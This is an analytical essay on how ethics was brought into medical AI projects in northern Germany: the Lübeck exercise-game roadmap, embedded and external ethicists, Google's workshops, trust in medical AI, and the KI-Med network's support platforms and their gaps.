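Blank and colleagues judge that the procedure was feasible and reached sufficient ethical depth. Two of them work at the Hub and the other two at the University of Hamburg, which was developing the game, so they are assessing a project they took part in. They had no comparison team without an ethicist, and they do not report whether the workshops changed the design. They do show that a development team can produce a draft roadmap in four and a half hours of workshops. If ten people attended every session, that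 is about 45 hours of working time, plus the ethicist's preparation, none of which was budgeted for in the project plan.

The largest gap is that users and physiotherapists took no part in the ethical analysis, although the developers used a user-centred process to design the game. Most of the social effects on the list are therefore hypothetical, as Blank and colleagues acknowledge. Physiotherapists and trainers received six votes, the most of any affected group, while the intended players received four. A short conversation with a few physiotherapists might have shown whether they feared for their jobs or would welcome the help.

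Blank and colleagues reply that a plausible but uncertain risk calls first for actions that reduce the uncertainty, and that the roadmap sets out the resources for consulting users later. This order is sensible, provided someone does consult the users later. Pilot actions and validation were still to be done when the article appeared in March 2024, and Bremen's share of KI-SIGS had ended in 2023. Blank and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a roadmap may assign tasks to a group that no longer exists. They expect the companies to be the most likely partners to take over, and recommend naming who is responsible for each action once the roadmap is complete, or ideally at the start.

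The vision statement was also narrower than the discussion that preceded it. Its goal is to improve older adults' well-being by motivating them to exercise, and it leaves out physiotherapists, the place of the game in society, and any commitment to include people or respond to them during development. The team is supposed to judge later decisions against this statement, so a feature that made players more eager to exercise but cut them off from their therapist would pass. Blank and colleagues suggest that teams revise the vision after finishing the roadmap.

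The collaboration's late start also limited the analysis. It began about a year after the project did, because hiring took longer than planned and the platform had to negotiate with other projects. By then, the group set aside any issue that could have called the whole project into question, such as the concern that people would spend even more time indoors, which five participants had voted for. At the planning stage, this concern might have led someone to ask whether a walking group would serve the same people better.

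Team members had little time for discussion, and the ethicists often took the absence of objections as consent. Blank and colleagues recommend explicit checkpoints at which everyone approves the interim results, since people who have agreed aloud are likely to feel more committed. The team can still abandon a roadmap after approving it.

Several of the problems the team took most seriously, such as social isolation and conflict between therapist and patient, have little to do with AI itself, a result that carries over to other AI projects. A checklist limited to biased data and unexplained results would not have covered these problems.

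### Closeness and independence

An ethicist who knows a project well can spot problems an outsider would miss, but may also come to share its aims. Blank and colleagues take this dilemma from Zwart and colleagues, who warned in 2014 that embedded ethicists can become "pre-formatted" by a project and co-responsible for its objectives. The Lübeck students who softened their criticism after getting to know the start-ups' founders had experienced something similar.

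The Munich researchers who proposed embedded ethics for medical AI nevertheless regard full membership in the team as the "gold standard". Blank and colleagues ask whether a roadmap drawn up early could replace or improve on it, because a team that has planned its ethical work may need to look for new issues less often in its meetings. A roadmap seems unlikely to do either for risks that only appear during development. If the software turned out to misjudge people who use a walking frame, for example, someone would still have to notice this in testing and see why it matters.

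The Lübeck group addressed the dilemma by dividing the work between two people. The embedded ethicist, an early-career researcher trained in business ethics and practical philosophy, prepared and moderated the workshops and contributed ethical expertise. These tasks can conflict, since a moderator has to keep the session moving while an ethicist may want to stop at a difficult point. The external ethicist, with a background in engineering and applied ethics, joined the first workshop and later reviewed the list of risks. Blank and colleagues report that this person could raise critical points without harming the mood in the team, whereas the mood might have suffered if the embedded ethicist had raised them alone.

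Blank and colleagues are convinced that the arrangement eases the dilemma. But the external ethicist belonged to the same consortium, and they concede that nobody has yet assessed whether this created conflicting aims. An ethicist whose wider programme benefits from successful projects is free of the team's daily pressures but still has a stake in its success. The embedded ethicist was not a full member of the team either, and Blank and colleagues say they used the term only temporarily. The embedded ethicist was therefore less close to the team than the gold standard demands, and the external ethicist was less independent than an outside reviewer would be. They also give no example of an objection from the external ethicist changing a conclusion, which would be the most direct evidence that the second role works.

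Blank and Herzog have kept working on the idea. The Ethical Innovation Hub's *Ethical Innovation Letter 1/2024* (2024) announced that they would speak on a "double-tiered approach" at a conference in Amsterdam that July.

### Munich's toolbox and Google's workshops

The Munich group has more experience and asks for more resources. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche et al., 2025) draws on seven health AI projects since 2019 and recommends at least one full-time post for the whole project. Its toolbox has nine methods: stakeholder analyses, literature reviews, ethnographic observation, interviews with project colleagues, focus groups, interviews with affected people and outside experts, bias analyses, workshops, and joint publication across disciplines.

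Several of these would have filled gaps in the exercise game project. In a Munich project on robots for older people, nursing students in focus groups suggested uses for the robots that the researchers had not thought of. A bias analysis of software that detects anomalies in chest X-rays found that the gap in performance between men and women was wider among old patients, which put old women at a particular disadvantage. Participants in the Lübeck workshop gave five votes to the risk that the game would work less well for people who looked different from those in its training data, which a similar analysis could have tested.

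Willem and colleagues admit that many projects cannot afford a full-time ethicist, especially in poorer countries. They advise such projects to embed someone in selected phases and to limit the topics, which is close to what the Lübeck group did. Like the Lübeck group, they report what proved useful in their own projects and do not compare outcomes with those of teams that worked differently.

In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) analysed a larger set of workshops, from outside medicine. Between 2019 and 2025, more than 70 workshops reached about 1,000 people in engineering teams at Google. Most lasted one or two days. Participants played users, regulators or opponents in a future scenario written for their own product, discussed the values at stake, and ended by drafting commitments for their project plans. Lange and colleagues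 wanted to know why engineers take some workshops seriously and dismiss others. They describe 24 ways workshops fail and derive nine principles for avoiding these failures.

As in Lübeck, teams at Google agreed too quickly, particularly where dissent carried social or professional risks, so silence was a poor sign of consent. To keep senior people from dominating, facilitators collected written answers before anyone spoke, much as the Ethics Canvas workshop did. There was evidence of lasting attention after workshops that put concrete commitments into existing planning documents, but usually little after those that ended in general discussion. This supports the decision to produce a roadmap, but also suggests that it should be part of the documents the developers already use.

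The Google workshops provide another reason for working in pairs. In one session, the lead facilitator made a mistake about the team's system and several engineers visibly withdrew. A colleague with stronger technical knowledge acknowledged the error, showed that the ethical point still held, and won the engineers back. An external ethicist trained in engineering could do the same. Yet Lange and colleagues warn that facilitators with strong technical backgrounds may accept the engineers' view of a problem uncritically. This can weaken the distance that the external role is supposed to protect.

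Lange and colleagues call their findings hypotheses from practice. They did not formally evaluate outcomes, the teams had volunteered, and the facilitators worked for the same company as the participants. Google's programme therefore does not resolve the question of independence, which the Lübeck trial also left open.

### Ethical demands as engineering requirements

SERAI, the Hub's systems engineering project, starts from the documents engineers already use. According to the Hub's *SERAI*, the project is to develop tools for medical AI that fit into model-based development, in which engineers describe a system in linked computer models and trace each requirement through them. The Hub works with a company experienced in systems engineering and a partner for science transfer.

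This approach suits the risk of wrong corrections, because engineers could require the game to withhold a correction whenever it cannot reliably detect the player's posture. Testers could then check the finished software against that rule. The shift in authority is much harder to put into a requirement, because no laboratory test will show whether older people have stopped trusting their own sense of how a movement feels. For such cases, Kabuth and Herzog plan to compare an ideal form of ethical reflection with what requirements management can handle, and to propose an accompanying process for the rest.

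The Hub's account of the project includes no results. It is not yet established whether development teams can use the method or whether it leads them to build different products.

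## From single projects to a regional support structure

The exercise game team could work with an ethicist because its consortium paid for one. A small company developing medical software on its own rarely has an ethicist. In *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, Herzog and Blank (2024) say they want regional networks to help developers do the ethical thinking themselves. They criticise two common proposals, which are to give developers clear ethical rules and to let them buy guidance from ethics experts.

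### Ready-made rules and hired experts

Part of their criticism is that people who call for closing the principles-to-practice gap often do so because they want AI to spread faster or the public to trust it more. Herzog and Blank develop this criticism with Bernd Carsten Stahl, of the University of Nottingham's computer science school, in a companion article, *Towards trustworthy medical AI ecosystems* (2024). They quote the European Commission's hope that an "ecosystem of trust" would "speed up the uptake of the technology", and cite the state chancellery of Schleswig-Holstein as an example of political talk about raising acceptance. Such talk ignores whether the AI deserves to be accepted. A patient is right to distrust a badly tested program, and a campaign that persuades her to trust it does not help her.

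The rest of the criticism concerns method. Herzog and Blank fear that actionable rules or outsourced guidance turn ethics into just another technical adjustment. This can happen with fairness, for example. Suppose a program screens two groups of 1,000 patients for a disease that affects 200 people in the first group and 50 in the second. In both groups it detects 90 per cent of the sick and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of the healthy, so it passes a rule requiring equal error rates. But an alarm is correct in 180 of 260 cases in the first group and in only 45 of 140 in the second, so the program would fail a rule requiring alarms to be equally dependable in both groups.

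As Herzog and colleagues note, a team may be unable to satisfy different notions of fairness at once. Engineers can tune the program to whichever notion is chosen, but choosing one is harder and depends on what follows an alarm. False alarms may matter little if the next step is a blood test, but they matter a great deal if it is surgery. Physicians and patients know more about these consequences than the engineers do.

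Herzog and Blank therefore want a philosophically informed discussion that includes people with first-hand knowledge. The participants would work out what a principle such as fairness means for a particular product in a particular setting. An ethicist can still help by organising the discussion instead of supplying the answer. But an organiser who condenses a team's worries into a list, as in the exercise game project, also shapes the answer.

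Rules have advantages over discussion. A company can apply a published checklist without hiring anyone, a hospital can compare two programs' results on the same test, and an outsider can check whether a program passed. It is much harder to check whether a company has reflected sincerely, since it could hold a workshop, publicize it and change nothing.

Herzog and colleagues concede part of this. They regard compliance tests as essential for communicating trustworthiness, and they recommend the responsibility-by-design standard, which is itself a set of procedural rules. They borrow three criticisms of existing ethics tools from Jessica Morley and colleagues: the tools do not check a developer's understanding of a principle against society's, they often identify problems without offering remedies, and they are designed for passing a test instead of building a habit. Better tools could correct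 the first two faults. The third is an objection to relying on checklists alone, so every product could still have to pass a minimum set of tests, with discussion of whatever the tests do not cover.

### Reliance and trust

The companion article, published online in *AI & Society* in October 2024, is about when patients and physicians have good reason to trust medical AI. It uses two accounts of trust from the philosophy of technology. On the rational-choice account, people weigh costs against benefits and trust someone or something because they expect it to perform. Trust in this sense is the same as reliance. On the motivation-attributing account, people also believe that the other party has adopted their goals, and they give up some control for that reason.

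A nurse relies on an infusion pump because it has always delivered the right dose. A dying patient may prefer some pain to being too drowsy to talk to her family. She trusts her physician to keep this wish in mind when setting the dose, even after she can no longer speak for herself.

The pump has no motives, so it cannot deserve the second kind of trust. The philosopher Mark Ryan concluded in 2020 that the notion of trustworthy AI is misguided, and Ratti's reply to Herzog on explicability similarly distinguished trusting people from relying on tools. Herzog and colleagues keep the expression in a derived sense, taken from work by Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong, in which a technology is trustworthy if the people responsible for it are.

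Those people have to meet moral and epistemic requirements. They must be truthful about their intentions and treat the trust placed in them as a reason to do what they are trusted to do. They must also be competent and know the limits of their competence. The makers of a dosing program would show this by telling a hospital, without being asked, that they had never tested the program on children.

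Patients rarely meet the manufacturers of medical technology. They trust a hospital, which trusts the manufacturer, and the hospital may be mistaken. Herzog and colleagues therefore want the hospital to explain enough about the manufacturer for patients to form some judgement of their own, but admit that this can fail because technology may change faster than people can learn to assess it.

In 2021, Andrea Ferrario and colleagues defended the simpler view that reliance is enough to explain trust in technology. This view has a practical advantage, because outsiders can measure performance, while a company can easily claim good motives. Herzog and colleagues answer that the richer notion of trust draws attention to people's values and suggests ways of governing innovation that go beyond reliability checks. This shows that the notion is useful, but not that reliance is not enough to explain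 trust. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully defended their framework, and that a rival theory might not need some of their proposals.

Their medical examples support their view better. In one, a difficult birth endangers both mother and child, and the mother would want the physicians to save the child first. Evidence of a surgeon's skill does not show whether the surgeon will act on that wish. But this surgeon is in the room and can know the patient. Herzog and colleagues suspect that shared motives matter less as social distance grows, and that where one side has far more power, people need checks, transparency and representatives. A software manufacturer is both distant and powerful, so by their own reasoning, the relationship between patients and manufacturers should rest mainly on reliance backed by checks. Physicians seem to agree. In a 2021 study by Andreia Martinho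 and colleagues, they both trusted and deeply distrusted technology companies, and they demanded regulation.

Motives still matter at a distance when something happens that testing did not cover. After releasing a program, a manufacturer may notice that hospitals are using its risk score to refuse treatment, a use it never intended. It can keep selling, since the score is as accurate as promised, or it can warn its customers. Regulators can verify accuracy far more easily than they can prescribe such a warning in advance. Herzog, Blank and Stahl (2024) draw the same distinction in *Trustworthy healthcare innovation ecosystems*, a conference abstract from February. Reliability checks and regulation suit safety and security, whereas a regional culture with the right support and incentives can probably only encourage developers to take up patients' values.

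### The responsible innovation platform

They call the setting of such a culture an innovation ecosystem, meaning the companies, universities, hospitals, public bodies and users whose interactions shape new products. Their example is KI-Med, a network for medical AI in northern Germany that grew out of the KI-SIGS consortium. Four shared services, known as platforms, supported its projects. One provided computing equipment and technical knowledge, one helped with regulatory approval and one ran the channels for collaboration. The fourth was the Hub's responsible innovation platform, which project teams were free to ignore.

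The platform offered strategic, operative and subsidiary support, a division that already appears in the title of the conference contribution *Strategic, Operative and Subsidiary Support to Transfer Responsible Research and Innovation* (2023). Strategic support helps a team plan its ethical work over the whole project. An example is the RRI roadmap for the exercise game, and Herzog and colleagues want other teams in the network to adopt the same standard.

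In operative support, an ethicist might join a team while it defines its task or chooses an algorithm, so that a possible bias comes up before anyone has trained the program. The Hub's platform also worked with the regulation platform on a survey of technical solutions to ethical and regulatory problems in medical machine learning.

Subsidiary support gives developers the means to work without an ethicist. It includes the Ethics Canvas and an introductory guide to ethical issues and possible remedies, which the platform adapted to local needs after workshops. It can reach the most teams for the least money. But, as with checklists, no one from outside notices what a team has overlooked.

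Herzog and colleagues would also like such a platform to study how local patients and physicians understand ethical principles, and to put developers in touch with others who have solved a similar problem. Companies would report their products' health outcomes, the values they pursue and even their business models, so that outsiders could compare what they say with what they do. A regional network would also have to work with other regions, because developers cannot reduce bias in the long run with data from one place. But people will have reason to share data more widely only if the network first protects it locally.

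Morley and colleagues proposed an independent ethics board that would develop a shared code and also audit the companies. Herzog and colleagues accept the board but assign the audits to a body outside the whole network. Their platform is supposed to work closely with companies. If it also did the audits, an ethicist who had spent months helping a team would be judging the results of that help. The external ethicist in the exercise game trial came from the same consortium, so they would not qualify as an auditor under this rule either.

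Independence solves only part of the problem. Herzog and colleagues repeat Morley's warning that the audited company usually produces all the data, while outside auditors may lack the resources to examine it properly and the authority to consider harms that might appear later. Even a fully independent body would therefore need money, access to the data and a wider mandate, and Herzog and colleagues do not specify who should provide them.

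### What KI-Med lacked

Herzog and colleagues then assess KI-Med against their own proposal. They describe its internal incentives as "gravely underdeveloped". A company that wanted to finish its product had little reason to spend time on a voluntary ethics service, especially one without success stories to advertise. The project leaders had also set the network's values themselves. Members might have chosen similar values, but no one can tell, and they have less reason to feel bound by values they did not help choose.

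Funding was also uncertain. When a looser network with several funders replaced KI-SIGS, the platforms were no longer guaranteed to continue. They depended largely on universities, whose researchers follow academic incentives. The network had no standards for reporting to the wider public beyond what the funding programme required. It was unclear who would monitor an algorithm's ethical performance over time, or why a company would pay for this.

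The most serious omission is research on what patients and physicians wanted from particular projects. The platform had planned such research but had too few resources to support it, let alone carry it out. It did study the expectations and ethical knowledge of developers, who were easier to reach because they made up the consortium. The exercise game project had the same gap. Applying a theory that derives trustworthiness from taking up patients' goals requires knowing those goals, so the lack of such research weakens the proposal more than the missing incentives do.

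*Verbundvorhaben*, the final report on KI-SIGS by the consortium's leader, UniTransferKlinik, is more favourable. It credits the exchange between platforms and projects with integrating AI into healthcare in a way that is technically advanced, compliant with regulation and "ethically responsible". The exchange may well have helped products towards approval. The ethical claim is harder to accept, since only one of the nine application projects drew up an RRI roadmap and the people running the ethics platform considered its resources insufficient. Their criticism deserves some weight because it reflects badly on their own work, though they also had an interest in making it, as the remedy would be better funding for platforms like theirs.

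### KI-Med after the consortium

The network has survived in a successor project, KiMeKo (short for "KI-Med collaboration platform"), which the federal research ministry began funding in July 2024. According to the University of Lübeck's *AI-Med Collaboration Platform*, it runs until the end of 2027 with 3.03 million euros. TU Hamburg's project entry, *Aufbau einer norddeuschen KI-Med-Kollaborationsplattform*, describes the skills left over from KI-SIGS and another project as "decentralized, unsystematized and in need of supplementation". This fits the fears of Herzog and colleagues about the transition. KiMeKo is meant to turn those skills into standardised methods, tools and workflows that speed up the development and approval of medical AI products.

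Neither description lists ethics as an aim. University computing institutes carry out all five subprojects, clinics and companies advise, and patients have no stated role. A catalogue of standard services could include some of the Hub's earlier work, especially the guide for developers, but not months of discussion between an ethicist and a team.

One part of KiMeKo does pursue the intelligibility Herzog has long argued for. Philipp Rostalski's institute, which helps run the Hub, is working on digital twins, computer models of individual patients that combine data from several medical devices. The first two applications are for ventilated patients in intensive care and for intelligent operating theatres. The models use probabilistic graphs so that staff can follow the reasoning and see how uncertain a result is. This could make the models intelligible, although explicability also requires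 someone to be accountable for them.

Other recent documents put economic goals first. An undated poster, the University of Lübeck's *Medizin und Intelligente Systeme an der Universität zu Lübeck*, links the network to northern Germany's prosperity and the transfer of AI to business. In October 2025 the university advertised a half-time post, lasting until the end of 2027, to help build a KI-Med ecosystem in Lübeck and the surrounding region. The duties listed in the University of Lübeck's *Transfer- und Wissenschaftsmanager/in (m/w/d)* (2025) include bringing researchers and companies together and alerting small firms to opportunities in digital health, but not ethics.

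The Hub meanwhile works with individual institutions. *Ethics and Responsible Innovation*, from the university cancer centre of Schleswig-Holstein (UCCSH), presents the Hub as a partner on the ethical, legal and social aspects of cancer research. Such partnerships keep ethicists close to medical projects but don't replace a service open to every developer in the region.

### Narrow AI, existential risk and the AI Act

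The proposal for trustworthy ecosystems covers narrow medical AI, meaning programs with a limited task, and perhaps a few tools with several uses. Herzog and colleagues give examples such as identifying tissue during an operation or marking structures in an X-ray. They exclude AI that would replace medical staff. They consider the problems they discuss pressing but unrelated to the risk that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and they list this among their article's limitations. Citing warnings by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, they call work on governance that could guarantee against such harms "highly laudable" and say it deserves at least one article of its own.

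This is a reasonable division of labour, since a regional ethics service for X-ray software has little influence over the companies that build the most powerful models. But the line between narrow and general-purpose AI is already becoming less clear within KI-Med. The University of Lübeck plans to let users request simulations from its digital twins through large language models, which are general-purpose systems. A physician could then receive a correct simulation with a misleading summary. The hospital would depend not only on the makers of the twin but also on the language model's developer, which may have no connection with the region.

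Herzog and Tim Schrills of Lübeck's Institute of Multimedia and Interactive Systems organised a workshop for 14 November 2024 on how the European Union's AI Act, which sets legal requirements for AI according to its risks, would affect AI research in Schleswig-Holstein. The Ethical Innovation Hub announced it as an exchange of information for anyone interested, with the state's AI strategy as background. The programme was to cover ethical, legal and social questions and how to design AI that complies with the law and suits its users. The Act could supply some of the incentive that KI-Med lacked, because legal duties can reach companies that would never volunteer for an ethics workshop. A company that has to document its risks anyway has more reason to accept help in finding them, but less reason to ask patients about goals that the law does not mention.
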